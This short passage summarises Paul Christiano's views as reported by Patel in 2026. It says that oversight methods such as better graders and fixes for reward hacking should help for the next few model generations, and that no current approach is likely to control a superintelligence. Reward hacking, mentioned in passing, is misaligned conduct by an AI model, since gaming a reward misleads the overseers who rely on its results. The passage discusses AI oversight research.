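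Christiano now expects oversight methods such as better graders and fixes for reward hacking to be useful for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.
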